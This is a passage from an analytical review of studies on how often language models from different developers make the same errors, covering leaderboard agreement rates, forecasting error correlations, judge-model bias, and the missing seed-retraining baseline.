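The largest comparison is still the 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which used models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The HuggingFace leaderboard covers open models, and Stanford's HELM also covers commercial ones.

| | HuggingFace | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement when both wrong | 0.423 | 0.60 |
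| Agreement expected from random guessing | 0.127 | 0.33 |
| Pairs above that level | 100% | 97.5% |

The averages include pairs from the same developer. The HuggingFace set also has up to five models from each person who fine-tuned other people's models, so some pairs probably share pretrained weights. Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each shared feature adds to agreement. They measured accuracy in standard deviations from the average model.

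| | HuggingFace | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 0.398 | 0.602 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | not included |
| First model's accuracy, per standard deviation | +0.014 | +0.055 |
| Second model's accuracy, per standard deviation | +0.013 | +0.054 |
| Product of the two accuracies | +0.023 | +0.026 |

The 0.398 also assumes different architectures. On HuggingFace, two otherwise average models with the same company and architecture should give the same wrong answer on about 54% of the questions they both get wrong, compared with 40% for two that share neither. On HELM, the company matters less than accuracy. Two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, should give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong.

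These coefficients don't isolate causes, because models with the same architecture are often fine-tuned from the same weights. The regression also doesn't measure how much training text any two companies share, and nobody knows the exact amount.

The comparison with random guessing shows only that models share errors. Two models trained on entirely different text could also exceed 0.33 if the questions had tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key, and so could two seeds of one recipe. Until someone measures how often two seeds agree on HELM, it is unclear whether 60% is high or low.

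Some newer studies use a better estimate of chance. Tieman and Markou estimate from other models how tempting each wrong answer is. They also ran every model five times, which gives 25 comparisons per question for each pair of models, so the result depends less on any one sampled answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models. Because models favour certain option positions, it replaced the flat one-third with a test that shuffled the labels while keeping each model's overall distribution of wrong answers. One comparison had only 12 questions that both models missed, too few for a significant result. On one question, all four models answered D but the key listed B, which may be a mistake.

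A preference for certain answer letters can create patterns that look like shared ignorance. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that such a preference was the largest pattern across 24 models, apart from differences in overall skill. When the order of the options changed, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. Most of it came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it may matter little among stronger models. Correcting for tempting options or favourite letters improves the estimate of chance agreement, but it doesn't show how often two runs of the same recipe would agree.

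### Forecasts from three companies' models

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports higher correlations. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. A model's error on each question was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini.

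All the questions were resolved between 2019 and 2025, so the models might have seen some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions (27.1%) on which all three models were correct and more than 95% confident. Without them, the mean correlation was 0.78, versus 0.77 on the full set. Leaked answers therefore don't seem to have produced the high correlation, although this filter can't detect answers that only one or two models had seen.

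A more serious problem is that both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose one forecaster always says 30% and another always says 40%. Their errors have a correlation of exactly 1, because both errors change only when the outcome does. Or suppose that two forecasters pick independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and half the questions resolve yes. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

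$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/12} = 0.75$$

Spiro found about the same. This means that zero is the wrong reference point for this measure. It doesn't mean that the three models' similarity was an accident, because they were much better than random numbers, with mean squared errors of 0.16 to 0.18 instead of 0.33.

Spiro compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters from an earlier study. That comparison would be convincing only if the human figures came from similar questions and used the same definition of error. A second training run of GPT-4o would be a better reference, because its errors would be measured against the same outcomes. There is a similar problem in an experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. Each error was the difference between a model's rating and a human's, so any oddity in the human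 rating affected every model's error.

### Current models as judges

Shared errors are a practical problem when one model judges another's answers, whatever the seed baseline is. Kim and colleagues used each judge model's own answers as the answer key and found that every judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because wrong answers that matched the judge's counted as correct. Goel and colleagues asked nine judge models whether other models' free-text answers were right. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65).

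The models in both studies are now old, but newer ones share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses and counted a choice as an error if it differed from the dataset's label. They used 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test of models that judge responses, and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences.

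| Judges | Accuracy, RewardBench | Error correlation, RewardBench | Accuracy, PKU-SafeRLHF | Error correlation, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |

With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, when one of the last three judges is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time. The RewardBench correlation is imprecise because each of these judges made only about 32 errors there. Its 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 0.68, which is still far above the zero expected if errors were independent.

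Hossain and colleagues tested whether these judges share errors simply because some items are hard. Adjusting for each item's difficulty for the small open models hardly changed the average correlation among the six commercial models. But items that are easy for a small model can still be ambiguous or mislabelled in ways that only affect strong ones. The researchers say their experiment doesn't identify the cause.

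### Has anyone used a seed baseline?

Hossain and colleagues come closest to comparing cross-developer correlations with a seed baseline. They trained two copies of a Qwen judge with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, changing only the training seed. The copies' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, while the average across different small models was 0.24. They reported the seed result to show that a new seed doesn't remove shared errors, and didn't use it as a ceiling for the other comparisons.

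If the other small models are as repeatable as Qwen, the correlation of 0.24 is about 64% of the baseline. The true ratio may be higher, because a baseline from fine-tuning seeds alone is probably too high. The Qwen baseline doesn't apply to GPT-5.6 Sol and its competitors, though. Their correlation of 0.56 is above 0.39, but two seeds of GPT-5.6 Sol might correlate well above 0.56.

Goel and colleagues also have a retraining result, though they didn't use it in their comparison of developers. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 15 two-option tasks, and about 11% of predictions changed when they used a different random half of the training data. Average accuracy was about 79% for the smaller models and 86% for the larger ones. The usual conversion gives a phi of roughly 0.67 for the smaller models and 0.53 for the larger ones. These values are approximate because they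 combine averages over 15 tasks. They are also not a pure seed baseline, because the training data changed between runs. Both runs in each pair started from the same pretrained model.

The missing baseline would be expensive to produce, because a second pretraining run costs about as much as the first. The second model would be no better on average, so developers have little commercial reason to train it, let alone release it. The multi-seed collections described earlier stop at 7 billion parameters, and those with public models are mostly much smaller. These models are also too weak for the tests used in the leaderboard studies. HELM's questions come from MMLU, on which even Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models were near chance when they had to choose a letter, so a baseline from those models would mostly measure how two runs guess. Extrapolating from the small models isn't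 safe either, because the BERT and Pythia results suggest opposite trends with size.

### Sibling models and repeated answers

Two models from one developer are an unreliable substitute for two seeds. They probably share much of their data and training code, but they usually differ in size, training length or release date, which makes them less alike than two seeds. Shared weights or distillation would make them more alike. We can't tell which effect is larger without knowing how the developer made both models.

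The evidence suggests that models from the same family can be a poor substitute for seeds of one model. In the judging experiment, Hossain and colleagues found an average RewardBench correlation of 0.42 between commercial models from different companies and 0.40 between the three Gemini models. If the Gemini pairs were a good substitute for seeds, models from different companies would already be about as correlated as two seeds of one model. It seems at least as likely that the Gemini models differ from each other more than two seeds would.

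Repeated sampling takes less compute and is easier to interpret. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters to estimate quantities that are hard to look up (Fermi problems). The models gave about 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. Errors were measured in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high counted as +1.

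Two answers from the same model had an error correlation of 0.906, and two answers from different models had one of 0.591. The first number is an upper limit on the seed baseline, not a measurement of it, because both answers come from the same weights. A retrained copy can't, on average, resemble a model's answers more closely than the model's own repeated answers do. If the models are similarly repeatable, the ratio of the cross-model correlation to the seed baseline is at least 0.591/0.906, or 0.65. If the seed baseline were 0.75, the ratio would be 0.79.

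Repeated sampling can therefore show that developers' models are close to the ceiling, but not that they are far from it. It is most useful when the cross-developer correlation is nearly as high as the correlation between a model's own answers. If each model's most probable answer were used instead, the upper limit would be 1 and the method would no longer help.

The correlation between models seems to come mostly from real variation in their errors from question to question. Every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but when Fortuna and Bertalanič removed that trend, the models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. They also flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible mistakes in the answer key, and removing these changed the shared error by only about 5%. Wrong answers in the key are therefore not the main source of the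 shared error, but it could still come from shared text or from questions that mislead models for other reasons.

### Two nearly identical pairs

Very high agreement can point to shared weights. Kim and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the HELM questions that both missed. The vision model is based on the related text model, so one would expect this agreement if most of the relevant weights were the same.

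Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed even more often, giving the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Those made up about 22% of HELM's questions, or roughly 3,100, so the models gave different wrong answers on about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were directly related.

Two separate training runs probably wouldn't produce answers this similar. Even tiny rounding differences made Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers disagree on more than 10% of images. But those classifiers were small, and nobody has published the corresponding figure for models like these on HELM. There is also no fixed limit on how often independent models can agree when both are wrong, so a high rate alone can't prove that two models were not independent.

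The two models might share a base model, one company might have licensed or distilled the other's model, or the leaderboard might have recorded one set of answers under both names. The agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these possible explanations. It is reason enough to check the records and compare the models on new questions, but it doesn't show that either company copied the other.

Less extreme values are harder to interpret. The regression predicts 74% agreement for two fairly accurate models from different companies, so 85% would be unusual but might still come from tempting wrong options and errors in the answer key. A seed baseline for the same test would show whether two independent runs often agree that much.

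### Are accurate models converging?

Kim and colleagues' regression suggests that more accurate models have more similar errors. Goel and colleagues found the same pattern in 130 models from HuggingFace's leaderboard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with other developers' models in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The trend was steeper for models trained to follow instructions.

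Seed baselines may also rise as models become more capable, so different developers' models could become more correlated without their recipes becoming more alike. For example, a cross-developer correlation that is always 80% of the baseline would rise from 0.32 to 0.56 if the baseline rose from 0.40 to 0.70. The usual interpretation of such a rise is that capable models are converging on the same mistakes.

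For CAPA, part of this increase follows from the formula. Suppose a model answers questions with $k$ options, always puts probability $c$ on its choice, spreads the rest evenly and is right on a share $c$ of the questions. Its CAPA with an exact copy of itself is

$$\kappa_{\text{copy}} = \frac{ks-1}{ks+k-2}, \qquad s = c^2 + \frac{(1-c)^2}{k-1}$$

With ten options, the highest possible CAPA is 0.05 at 30% accuracy, 0.16 at 50% and 0.31 at 70%. A weak model of this kind can't have a high CAPA with any equally accurate and confident model, because it spreads so much probability over answers it doesn't choose.

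Confidence can have an even larger effect. If the model is still right half the time but assigns 90% probability to each answer it chooses instead of 50%, its CAPA with a copy rises from 0.16 to 0.75, even though its answers are the same. If instruction tuning makes models more confident, that could help explain the steeper trend. Goel and colleagues suggest another explanation, that developers use similar instruction datasets, and both may be right.

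But the probabilities can't explain the whole pattern. Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with other similarity measures, and Kim and colleagues' measure uses only the chosen answers. Similarity was only slightly higher on the harder questions, so the trend isn't simply a result of strong models failing on them.

Wrong answer keys could still produce a similar trend. Suppose the key to a four-option test is wrong on 5% of questions, and two models make independent errors, choosing randomly among the wrong options. They agree on 35% of the questions marked wrong for both if each gives the true answer half the time, and on 78% if each gives it 90% of the time. The more accurate models make few real errors, so most of the errors they appear to share are questions where both gave the true answer. In this example, models trained from different seeds of one recipe would show much of the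 same increase.

The choice of measure also matters. Kim and colleagues repeated their regression with the agreement rate on questions that at least one model misses. On HuggingFace, two models that are each one standard deviation below average accuracy then have about the same predicted agreement as two that are each one standard deviation above it. Higher agreement there goes with having similar accuracy. On HELM, the more accurate pair still agrees more.

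A rough comparison suggests that accuracy alone could account for a good part of the difference in error correlation between the two groups of models on RewardBench. For two-option tests, the calibration rule given earlier gives a predicted seed baseline of $(0.5-e)/(1-e)$ at error rate $e$. This is 0.24 at the small open models' error rate and 0.46 at that of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The observed correlations are 0.20 and 0.56, so the predicted baseline rises by 0.22 while the observed correlation rises by 0.36.

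It explains much less on PKU-SafeRLHF. There the two groups' accuracies are 65% and 71%, and the predicted baseline rises only from 0.23 to 0.30, but the observed correlation rises from 0.29 to 0.60. The three commercial judges clearly share something that the small models don't. They may have learned similar preferences from similar data, which would be real convergence. Or each may judge more consistently and disagree with the same debatable labels, in which case two seeds of any one of them would also correlate very highly. Calibration can't show which explanation is right, because real models often share more errors than the rule predicts, as the BERT copies did.
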